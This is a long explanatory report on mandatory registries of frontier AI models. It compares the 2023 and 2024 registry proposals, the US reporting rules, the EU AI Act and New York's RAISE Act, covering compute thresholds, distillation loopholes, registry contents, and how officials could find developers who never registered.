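# How a mandatory registry of frontier AI models could help governments find non-compliant systems and enforce existing law

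## What an AI model registry is and why it was proposed

An AI model registry is a government database in which AI developers are legally required to register their models or their companies. An entry usually gives the developer's name, address and contact details, and more detailed designs also include technical facts about each model. Recent laws and proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. China, the European Union and New York State require some AI developers to file this kind of information, and the US federal government also did for a little over a year.

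Supporters hope that registries will help officials understand the technology better and write better laws. They also argue that an authority with a list of models and the companies responsible for them could find developers who break safety rules and identify which models to audit or even stop developing. It could also detect violations of existing laws, including those on biological weapons and exports.

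A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had 175 billion of them. During training, the developer's computers run huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough hardware can run the model without paying for the training. A model is called open-weight if its developer has put the weights online for download. Nobody can recall such a model, because anyone who has a copy can keep running it.

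Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this adjusting takes. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's law treats a model trained with more than that as a frontier model. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, favour compute as a measure because developers can calculate it from their hardware and training time, and because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The link between compute and capability is loose, and it changes as training methods improve.

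### Registration, licences and standards

Registration requires less of a company than a licence or a mandatory standard does. Under a licensing system, an authority decides in advance whether someone may do something, such as practise medicine, and can later withdraw that permission. A mandatory standard, such as a food safety rule, governs how something is done. A regulator might not enforce it until the product is on sale, and might fine a violator without taking the product off the market. Registration only requires a company to tell the state that it exists and what it does. For instance, a food facility that serves the US market gives the Food and Drug Administration its name, address, contact details and categories of food.

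A registry requirement can work much like a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large frontier developer (one with over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, counting affiliates) may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Unlike a licensing law, however, the act does not let officials reject a complete and truthful statement because they consider the model dangerous.

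The basic legal use of company registration is to name an agent who can accept legal papers on the company's behalf. Delivering those papers, known as service of process, is how a lawsuit starts, including one brought by a public authority. McKernon and colleagues take this as their model, in which registration makes a corporation visible and therefore open to suit.

Registries in dangerous trades go further. US laboratories that handle certain pathogens and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, listing the substances they will hold, the people with access and the security measures in place. Inspectors then confirm the information. The list helps inspectors find a laboratory, but they need a separate legal power to enter it, which in this case comes from the programme's rules.

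### The 2023 proposal

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, proposed a national registry for large AI models in July 2023, four months after the release of GPT-4. Her co-authors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who then headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that governments knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess at what their rivals had.

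The proposal was for a national registry of models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4. In the United States, a secure office in a department such as Commerce or Energy could run it. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the weights and the data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would share responsibility for compliance. A developer who filed a deceptive description would face at least removal from the registry, which would amount to a ban because unregistered models could not legally be deployed or used.

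Hadfield and colleagues argued that registration would give governments basic insight into whether there was a substantial risk that use of a model might violate export controls or other laws. Civil servants would then be "better able to enforce" those laws, including restrictions on biological weapons. Registration would also help distinguish developers by motive. Because the duty is light, honest firms have little reason to resist it, so law enforcement would have reason to look more closely at a firm that evades it.

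The sorting argument does not apply to developers whose models officials don't know about, because refusing to register is suspicious only if somebody knows that the firm has a model to register. Hadfield and colleagues partly concede this when they say they expect most, if not all, compliance to come from people who mean no harm.

The registry's proponents did not ask for safety rules to go with it. They thought existing law already prohibited many of the most troubling uses of frontier models, and that licensing could be added later where needed, for example for models that help run the power grid.

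### The 2024 report and its enforcement argument

In September 2024, Hadfield published a report with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng, with Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators. It expands the short essay into a design of about sixty pages. The report keeps the essay's provisions on confidentiality and the duty on business customers, adds fines, and proposes registration before a model's public release. Enforcement is one of the registry's four purposes, along with monitoring the technology, preparing for new rules and building expertise inside government.

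The registry proposal is based on the possibility that governments might require certain things of frontier developers: further safety evaluations, third-party audits, better information security or, in extreme cases, a pause in development. In 2024 this was largely a guess about future law. New York has since passed an act that will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The act does not give the state the power to order a pause.

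An authority that wants to apply such a rule has to know which models the rule covers. McKernon and colleagues observed that only a handful of leading labs could build frontier models at the time, and governments can identify a lab as well known as OpenAI without a registry. A registry would help more with finding a company that crosses the threshold without publicity, or with telling apart the many versions of a model that a well-known company has in use. McKernon and colleagues note that the GPT-3 family alone had grown to at least fifty versions.

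The third premise is that a registry supplies this knowledge. McKernon and colleagues call it "essential for identifying non-compliant models", but a list of entries only identifies the models that a rule covers. Finding out which of those models break the rule requires an audit or some other check on what the developer has done. A registry that records models only when they are about to be released to the public would also have no entry for a new model still in training, which is the kind of model a development pause would most naturally target. McKernon and colleagues accept that models can do harm before release and recommend earlier oversight in the long term, but judge it too demanding for now.

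The report's final argument for a registry is that it would be important for "proactively identifying violations of legislation that already exists", such as laws on biological weapons and export controls. The 2023 essay was more cautious, referring only to insight into the risk of a violation. This argument is the least developed part of the report's case. It takes up a single sentence, which doesn't explain how a registry entry would reveal a violation. Under the report's own design, some entries would at most provide leads. For instance, developers would have to state whether they trained a model on biological data. That might justify a question to the developer, but it would be very far from evidence of a weapons programme, because so much ordinary medical research uses the same kind of data.

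The same report recommends, for practical reasons, that the registry include no mandatory standards or licensing. McKernon and colleagues argue that AI safety evaluations and security practices were still immature, so a regulator would be enforcing rules whose effects nobody understood well. They add that licensing would cost regulators and developers more, slow down releases and provoke the industry.

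With this registry alone, an authority could penalise a developer only for failing to register or for filing false information. Safety rules, and powers to audit a model or halt its development, would have to come from other laws. The registry's proposers insist that it is no "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they also list licensing, tiered access and mandatory off-switches among the things it could later support, so a wary developer could reasonably doubt that assurance.

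### Three kinds of non-compliance

The phrase "non-compliant model" covers three situations. Suppose a country requires every developer of a frontier model to register the model, report its training compute, and follow a published safety framework.

Officials cannot use the registry alone to find a frontier model that its developer never registered, because the model has no entry. Someone must first learn of the model another way, perhaps from a cloud company or an employee. An official can then check the registry and confirm that the entry is missing.

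A developer misreports if it files but understates its compute or omits information the law requires. The authority then at least has the developer's name, address and statement, but it still needs an independent figure to check the statement against.

A developer that files a full and accurate entry and then ignores its safety framework is in breach. Its entry may be perfect, and reading it more closely will not bring the violation to light. What the registry contributes is the identity of the company and someone to contact. (A developer that ignores its framework and also stays out of the registry counts as unregistered, since the authority has to find it before anything else can happen.)

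New York's act divides enforcement in a similar way. The office that keeps the registry may impose penalties, after notice and a hearing, on a company that fails to file or submits false information. To penalize a large developer for failing to comply with its own safety framework, the attorney general has to go to court.

### Mandatory registration so far

China announced a national algorithm registry in 2021 and extended it in 2022 and 2023. McKernon and colleagues report that providers of algorithms that generate content, or that could sway or mobilise public opinion, must file their name, field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The registry's main purpose is to manage the effect of AI on public opinion, so the duty to file depends on what a system does, not on how much compute went into it.

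The US reporting requirement was closer to the registry that Hadfield and her co-authors proposed. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For models with potential military as well as civilian uses, developers also had to report current and planned training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues knew of no model above the threshold.

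That same month the Commerce Department tried to turn the order into a regular reporting requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was a proposed rule that also covered large computing clusters. According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, it rested mainly on Biden's order and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence. Companies would have reported every quarter and answered the bureau's follow-up questions. According to AGORA's summary of the proposal (2024), covered companies with nothing to report would have had to affirm that too. This provision was well designed for enforcement, because a company that concealed a training run would have had to put a false statement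 on record.

The public comment period on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Trump signed another order that, according to Alston & Bird, directed agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI. The Commerce Department appears to have let the proposal lapse. FR Tracker's record of the proposal (2024) shows no final rule, and it is unclear whether the department formally withdrew it.

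The EU's AI Act requires certain AI systems to be registered based on their use, for example in education or law enforcement. Since August 2025, it has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, based mainly on how much compute they used for training.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The registry belongs to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. The office's first full-time employee was not announced until September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office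 gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The portal opened on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, which was still being staffed, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Hochul announced both the portal and a research centre that will test frontier models independently. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," she said in SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The registry itself still relies on what companies report, at least until someone checks an entry. Strictly speaking, it is also a registry of developers, because the act requires a large developer to identify itself, its offices, its main owners and three contacts for official inquiries, but not to list its models. Developers publish facts about each model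 in separate reports on their own websites.

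## Which developers must register, when, and with what information

The EU's AI Act requires a list of models, and McKernon and colleagues proposed a registry of models in 2024, whereas New York's registry is of developers. The three differ in which developers they cover and how early they apply, so a developer may have to report a model under one and have no obligations under another.

### The entry tests

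McKernon and colleagues wanted to catch every model that could do serious harm without filling the registry with thousands that could not. Testing what a model can do would be the obvious way to tell them apart, but they judged the tests available in 2024 inadequate. They fell back on quantities that tend to grow along with capability, and set the thresholds just above the largest models of the day so that developers would not have to register old ones. In their example, a developer would register any model that met at least one of these conditions:

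- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one;
- at least 10¹² active parameters, meaning the weights a model actually uses at any one time, since some models use only a small share of their weights for each token;
- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the developer trained the model mainly on data from a high-risk field, or if someone has demonstrated that it makes harm in such a field easier.

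The high-risk fields are nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons and toxicology, biology, cybersecurity, and the ability of a model to copy or improve itself. The token and parameter conditions matter for models with an unusual ratio of parameters to training data. For example, a model with 20 billion parameters and 10¹⁴ tokens of training data would need only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but its developer would still have to register it.

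The EU relies mainly on a compute threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", the act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could do across the EU. (McKernon and colleagues put the threshold at around 10²⁶, which is ten times too high.) The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users.

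The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, but only frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue must file a disclosure statement. California uses the same thresholds, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but does not require this filing. California's bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and its sponsors raised it in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

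### A worked example

Training compute is usually estimated as six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each training token. Roughly two of these, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's output, and about four calculate how each weight should change. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters (2 × 10¹¹) on 50 trillion tokens (5 × 10¹³) would therefore take about 6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

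That is above the EU's threshold but below New York's. Suppose the developer then adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well. If this takes another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total comes to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above both thresholds. New York counts the later stage because its total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original run. A developer that planned both stages from the start would be a frontier developer in New York as soon as training began, since the definition includes anyone who has started training and intends to pass the threshold.

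The 2024 design lets a developer's reported compute differ from an independent assessment by up to 10%, which is a flaw when a model is this close to a threshold. If the assessed figure is 1.1 × 10²⁶, the developer could report 10% less, or 9.9 × 10²⁵, and have no duty to register under the compute test. A simple fix would be to require registration whenever the upper end of the error range crosses the threshold.

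The table applies the three sets of tests to this model and three real ones. The compute figures for the real models are estimates from the same formula.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 2024 proposal | EU | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, before reinforcement learning | 6 × 10²⁵ | Only if shown to have a high-risk capability | Yes | No |
| Example, after reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer's revenue is over $500 million |
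| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Only if shown to have a high-risk capability | Only if the Commission designates it | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Only if shown to have a high-risk capability | Only if the Commission designates it | No |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, as a biological model | No | No |

### What the compute tests miss

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training used about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption, and about a thirtieth of New York's threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On several mathematics and programming tests, R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available.

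Gains in efficiency will keep producing such cases. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. If that rate has held since their report came out in September 2024, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from September 2024 with between an eighth and a tenth of the compute, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. A fixed threshold therefore captures a shrinking share of the models it was meant to cover, even as the largest companies spend enough to stay above it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

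Distillation is a quicker way to stay below the compute threshold. A developer uses a strong model to produce many answers, then trains a smaller model on them. In January 2025 DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned several small open-weight models on them. One of these started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, and after fine-tuning it outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on a well-known mathematics competition. Nearly all of the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the table went into Alibaba's original training. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, one pass through DeepSeek's data would have used less than a thousandth of that compute.

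New York's legislators had anticipated this. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 also treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, still described that clause in January, but the final text doesn't have it. Davis Wright Tremaine report that Hochul had objected that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and a rule that depended on whether a small model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to a large one would have been hard to apply. It is unclear whether that is why the clause was removed. The clause would probably have missed DeepSeek's fine-tuned model too, because the fine-tuning needed far less than $5 million of compute.

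A related gap concerns companies that build on other companies' models. Suppose a large company downloads an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. The resulting model has used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so it seems to meet New York's definition of a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10²⁶. On a literal reading, nobody has to file a statement because of this model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies a model as a developer in its own right if it adds more than a third of the original compute. The company in this example added 22%, which is below that threshold, though in Europe the original developer should already have notified the Commission.

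Most specialised models are too small to meet general compute thresholds. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its collaborators released in early 2025, can generate new DNA sequences. Its developers trained the larger version, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion tokens of genetic sequence. New York's act would not cover a model trained only on DNA even if it used a hundred times as much compute, because the act covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The 10²³ FLOP threshold in McKernon and colleagues' 2024 report would easily cover Evo 2. They took that figure from President Biden's executive order, which used it for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

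However, they extended it much further, to any model shown to lower the barrier in one of the listed fields. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after 2.4 trillion tokens, which is within the means of a well-funded university group. Computer security is one of the fields, and by November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) had reported that models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A broad reading of the condition might now bring in a great many small models that help somewhat with hacking, creating the bloated registry that the report set out to avoid. The condition also doesn't specify who must show that a model lowers the barrier, or how strong the evidence must be.

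Compute is still a useful test because a developer can calculate it before training starts, which is impossible with a capability test, and an official can check it against outside records. It works best as a first filter that an authority can adjust. The EU has the most freedom to adjust it, because the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and can also designate individual models. California's bill originally let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but according to the State Assembly's analysis, an amendment replaced this power with yearly advice from the state's technology department to the legislature. New York's office will likewise recommend changes in an annual report, starting in 2028.

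### Registering companies instead of models

Some of these problems seem smaller if the registry lists companies instead of models. Fines and court orders are directed at companies anyway. Companies also change less often than models, and officials would not have to decide whether each release is a new model or a new version of an old one. Officials who know that a company builds frontier models can also ask about its distilled and specialised models, which would never qualify for their own entries in a registry of models.

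Deciding which companies must file is difficult. Revenue is easy to establish from accounts, and a revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork, but a company can build a dangerous model without selling it to anyone. At the rate used earlier, 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $110 million at $4 per chip-hour. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without a product on the market. A company like that could pay for many training runs of this size and still have too little revenue to be required to file in New York.

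New York's definition counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a large company can't avoid the definition by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. It doesn't count the revenue of outside investors who lack control. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a start-up that sells nothing in 2026 and takes in $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028.

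A spending test would handle this better. The first version of New York's act partly took this approach. According to Mondaq, its main definition of a frontier model required compute costs of more than $100 million. Spending on computing or research is harder to look up than revenue, particularly for a private company, but a developer needs the money before it can build the model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of companies among the decisions California still has to make in implementing its law.

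EconoTimes notes that developers below New York's revenue threshold, like larger ones, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. They must also publish a report when they release a frontier model. But the office has no list of these developers, so it may first learn that one exists when something has gone wrong.

### When registration is due

The 2024 report proposes that developers register a model before giving members of the public access to it, whether as a download or through an online service. McKernon and colleagues knew that other industries register earlier. In the United States, makers of new drugs register before clinical trials, pesticide makers before manufacturing, and builders of nuclear plants at the design stage.

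The proposal delays registration for two reasons. An early entry would be less reliable, because the developer wouldn't yet know what the model could do or how much compute fine-tuning would take. Early registration would also create much more paperwork, since developers train many models they never release.

Both are good reasons not to require a full entry at the start of training. They are weaker objections to a short notice, because officials need only a company name, a contact and an approximate compute figure to know which large training runs are under way, and the developer has all three before training starts.

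Under the report's rule, a developer can also use a finished model for its own research for months without registering it, and never has to register it if it never releases it. The rule is also unclear about models offered only to selected business customers, who may or may not be "members of the public". New York's definition of deployment avoids this ambiguity by covering any third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

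New York's filing duty applies the earliest of the three on paper, because developers must file before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. The act doesn't define "operate", but the word would naturally cover a model used only by the developer's own staff. The duty also depends on where the activity happens, so a company training its first frontier model entirely in Texas doesn't have to file in New York until it starts using the model or offering it to customers there.

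Under the EU act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute condition or they learn that it will. According to the act's preamble, developers can know this before training is complete because training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. The duty falls on companies that put models on the EU market, so it does little about a developer that intends to keep its model for itself or sell it only elsewhere.

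According to McKernon and colleagues, the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would also have covered a company's expected activities over the next six months.

How much these differences matter depends on when an authority wants to act. For example, a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that starts on 1 March with 10,000 chips takes about 231 days and ends in mid-October. The company's engineers then use the model until it goes on sale on 1 December. Suppose that on 1 July, a government with the power to do so orders everybody to stop training models above 10²⁶ FLOP until new safety tests are ready.

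If developers register models only at deployment, the registry has no entry for this model in July and won't have one for another five months. Officials can only guess about it from the company's older models, if there are any. Under the EU's rule, the company should have notified the Commission by the middle of March at the latest, assuming it planned to sell in Europe. Under the abandoned US rule, the company would have had to report the run as a planned activity before starting it.

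New York's registry falls in between. If the company already has a statement on file, it can begin the new run without filing anything more, because the statement is about the company and nothing about the company has changed. In July the state would have three people it could call, but nothing would prompt it to call them about this model.

The state may learn about the model another way once training is over. Large frontier developers must send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. These summaries are due every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. In the example, a summary sent between mid-October and the end of November could reveal the model before it goes on sale, but too late for an order to stop its training.

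### Versions, families and updates

A registry of models needs a rule about what counts as one model. Developers release modified versions constantly, and requiring a full entry for each would overwhelm both the developers and the registry's staff. McKernon and colleagues borrowed a solution from the Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company register medicines together if they have the same active ingredient and differ only in strength. Under their proposal, a developer would register a "family" of models. The entry would describe the member that ranks highest on each of several measures: size, training compute, amount of training data, and specific dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons.

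A new version would need a complete submission if it exceeded the family's previous best on any of these measures by a set margin (the report suggests 20%). Otherwise, the developer would submit only its name. In the example above, adding 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning to the earlier 6 × 10²⁵ is an 83% increase, so the developer would have to make a complete submission if the earlier model was already in the registry. Adding 10²⁵ FLOP would be a 17% increase, so the developer would have to submit only the new version's name.

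A small amount of well-chosen training can change a model a great deal, and the compute measure would not detect the change. McKernon and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which mostly continued whatever text a user typed until OpenAI's fine-tuning turned it into the conversational ChatGPT. Their fourth measure, dangerous abilities, is meant to detect such changes, but they concede that reliable tests for those abilities didn't yet exist when they wrote.

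The 20% rule also needs more careful wording, because the report's phrase "previously most capable" model is ambiguous. If it means the last model with a full entry, small increases will eventually require a new submission. If it means the last model released, a developer could raise compute by 19% four times, doubling the original figure, and file only names.

Developers would have an incentive to register all their models as one family. To discourage this, the report proposes that all members of a family have the same security measures and the same status as open or closed models. If one version triggered a new legal duty, the duty would apply to all of them. A developer with one dangerous model and twenty harmless ones would therefore have good reason to register them separately. A family would also close to new members after two years, because progress in training methods could make a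 2030 model far more capable than a 2027 model with the same size, data and compute.

Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year, whether or not they had released anything. McKernon and colleagues thought the Commerce Department's quarterly schedule would put constant pressure on companies for little extra information, and that a yearly one would leave the registry out of date. The routine check matters for changes that don't involve a new version, such as weakening the security around an old model or opening it to new kinds of customer.

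New York's statement lasts two years. A developer must renew it sooner if any of the information changes materially or if ownership of the frontier model changes. The second condition is strange, since developers don't have to name a frontier model in the statement.

### What a registry entry would contain

The left-hand column below condenses the 2024 report's recommendations on what a registry entry should contain. The right-hand column gives the question that each item could help an enforcement official answer.

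| Information in the entry | Enforcement question |
|---|---|
| Developer's legal name, registration or tax number, legal form, address, ordinary and emergency contacts | Whom does the authority call, fine or sue? |
| Name of the model family and of each version, whether it is on the market, release date | Which versions does an order cover, and did the developer register before release? |
| Licence, and whether users can get the weights, training data or code | Can the developer still withdraw the model? |
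| Total and active parameters, the total accurate to within 10% | Does the model cross a size threshold, and is the compute figure plausible? |
| Training compute, including later training, accurate to within 10% | Which laws with a compute threshold apply? |
| Number of training tokens, accurate to within 5%, and types of data used | Did the developer use data, such as genetic sequences, that brings in special rules? |
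| General description of the architecture, meaning how the model's parts fit together | Is this really a version of a registered model, or a different one? |
| Total capacity of the computing clusters, name of any cloud provider and, less firmly, the number and type of chips | Who else has records of the training run, and did it use restricted chips? |
| Security measures for the weights, code and training data | Does the developer have the protections that the law or its own framework requires? |
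| Safety and capability tests that the developer ran, with results | Did the developer know of a danger when it released the model? |
| Main purpose, other important uses found during development, public documentation | Do rules for a particular use, such as medicine or policing, apply? |
| How the developer monitors the model after release, and what makes it alert the authorities | Should the developer have noticed and reported an incident? |

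Most of the answers help an official determine which rules apply to a model, but fewer help determine whether the developer has followed them. The test results are the most promising item for checking compliance, but they are also the item the developer controls most. The report would not require any particular test. A developer would describe only the tests it chose to run, so a company that avoided testing for a dangerous ability would have nothing to report about it.

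McKernon and colleagues deliberately would not ask developers where their training data came from or who owned the copyright, because developers guard this information closely and would fight a registry that required it. They also would not ask for the location of data centres, which could help a saboteur. These concessions are sensible if the aim is to get a registry passed into law, but they would make enforcement harder, since an inspector who wanted to visit a data centre would have to get the address from somebody else.

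The report lists ownership as optional, among items it describes as less vital or less practical to share. These also include the percentage of foreign ownership, the parent company and the model's major customers. New York, by contrast, asks for little besides the company's identity and its owners.

### New York's disclosure statement

Under section 1428 of the act, a large frontier developer must file a statement giving every name under which it does business, along with its offices, main owners and contacts. The main owners are everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer, or did at any time in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is listed on a stock exchange, it has to name only current owners of at least 50%. Few large listed companies have a shareholder with half the equity, so a listed developer will often name no owners, while a subsidiary will name its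 parent. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

Officials can use these statements to find out whom to contact at each company and sometimes who owns it. The statements don't have to include the number of models the company has, their names or the compute used to train them. Developers also publish a separate report when they release a model, which covers such matters as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. These reports don't have to include training compute either. The act's duties therefore depend on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the act does not expressly require any developer to report its training compute to the state.

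The office could change this. The act requires a disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and another section lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The law firm Davis Polk expects such regulations to go through public notice and comment. A rule could require each registered developer to list its frontier models, including those in training, and estimate the compute for each. The list would take up perhaps a page of the form, and it would give the state most of the information that the 2024 report proposed collecting through a registry to identify models, and sooner.

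### The EU's notification and list

The EU divides the information among a notification, a public list and a file that the developer keeps. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the compute condition. The developer can argue at the same time that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as posing systemic risk.

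The act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission can add models that no developer has reported, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, so the list can include distilled or unusually efficient models that fall below 10²⁵ FLOP. New York's office has no similar power to declare that a developer belongs on its registry.

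The developer puts most of the technical detail in documentation that it keeps current and gives to the Commission's AI Office on request. This documentation covers much of what McKernon and colleagues wanted in a registry: architecture, parameter count, the type and origin of the training data, training compute and training time. For models with systemic risk, it also describes how the developer evaluated the model and tested it against deliberate misuse. A developer based outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative in the EU, who holds a copy of the documentation.

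This arrangement keeps sensitive material out of a central database but makes searches slower. An official with a full registry could find every model trained on biological data in a few minutes. In the EU, the AI Office would first have to request the documentation for each model and wait for it. It would also have to allow for older models, because developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the act.

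## Finding false entries and developers who never registered

Developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to register, so officials could end up with good records mainly of the companies that concern them least. Hadfield and colleagues hoped that evasion would show officials whom to investigate, but officials can notice that a company has failed to register only if they already know it has a large model.

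A tax office notices a missing return because employers and banks separately report the same income. To notice an unregistered developer, a registry office similarly needs a second list of companies that may have trained a frontier model, drawn from records those companies don't control.

New York is starting without such a list. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), neither the act nor the state's announcement names a company that it covers, so each developer has to identify itself. This hardly matters for famous companies, because rivals and journalists can check whether they are missing from the office's public list. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic within a day of the portal's opening.

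A company's absence from the registry is only a reason to ask it why. The company may have too little revenue to be covered, have used less compute than people assumed, or do nothing with frontier models in New York. In the first year or two, it may not have read the law. Failure to register starts to look suspicious once an official has written to the company to explain the duty and still received nothing.

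That leaves the companies nobody would think of writing to. Officials could look for them in several places.

| Source | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Makers and distributors of chips and servers | Who bought enough hardware for a frontier training run |
| Data-centre and power records | Utilities, grid operators, planning authorities | Where the large computing sites are and how much electricity they use |
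| Cloud customer records | Cloud companies | Who rented chips, how many and for how long |
| Public releases | Hosting sites and developers' own papers | That a model exists, and often its size |
| Whistleblower reports | Employees and contractors | What a company did and what it knew |
| Provenance tests | Anyone who can query the models | Whether one model probably derives from another |

### Chips, buildings and electricity

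Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they average 40% of the peak. Together they perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10¹⁹, operations per second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A company with 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days, and one with 1,000 would need nearly eight years.

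A list of everyone with at least 8,000 of these chips would therefore include nearly every company that could cross New York's threshold within a year on its own hardware. Newer chips are faster, so the list should use total operations per second rather than the number of chips. The list would not show which companies had crossed the threshold, because the owner of 100,000 chips could complete a dozen such training runs in a year or use the chips all year only to run a finished model for customers.

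No general US rule appears to require chip makers to tell the government who their domestic buyers are. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chips going to companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if certain reporting requirements are met. The federal government may therefore have better records of American companies' chips in Malaysia than of those in Texas. Sales records also go out of date when the first buyer resells the chips, leases them or smuggles them abroad.

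Large computing sites are hard to hide from the electricity company. A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, draws up to 700 watts, and cooling, networking and the rest of the server roughly double that. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, the average demand of more than 100,000 American homes. Its owner needs a grid connection, building permits and usually permits for backup generators, which leave records with utilities and local authorities. EU law also requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year.

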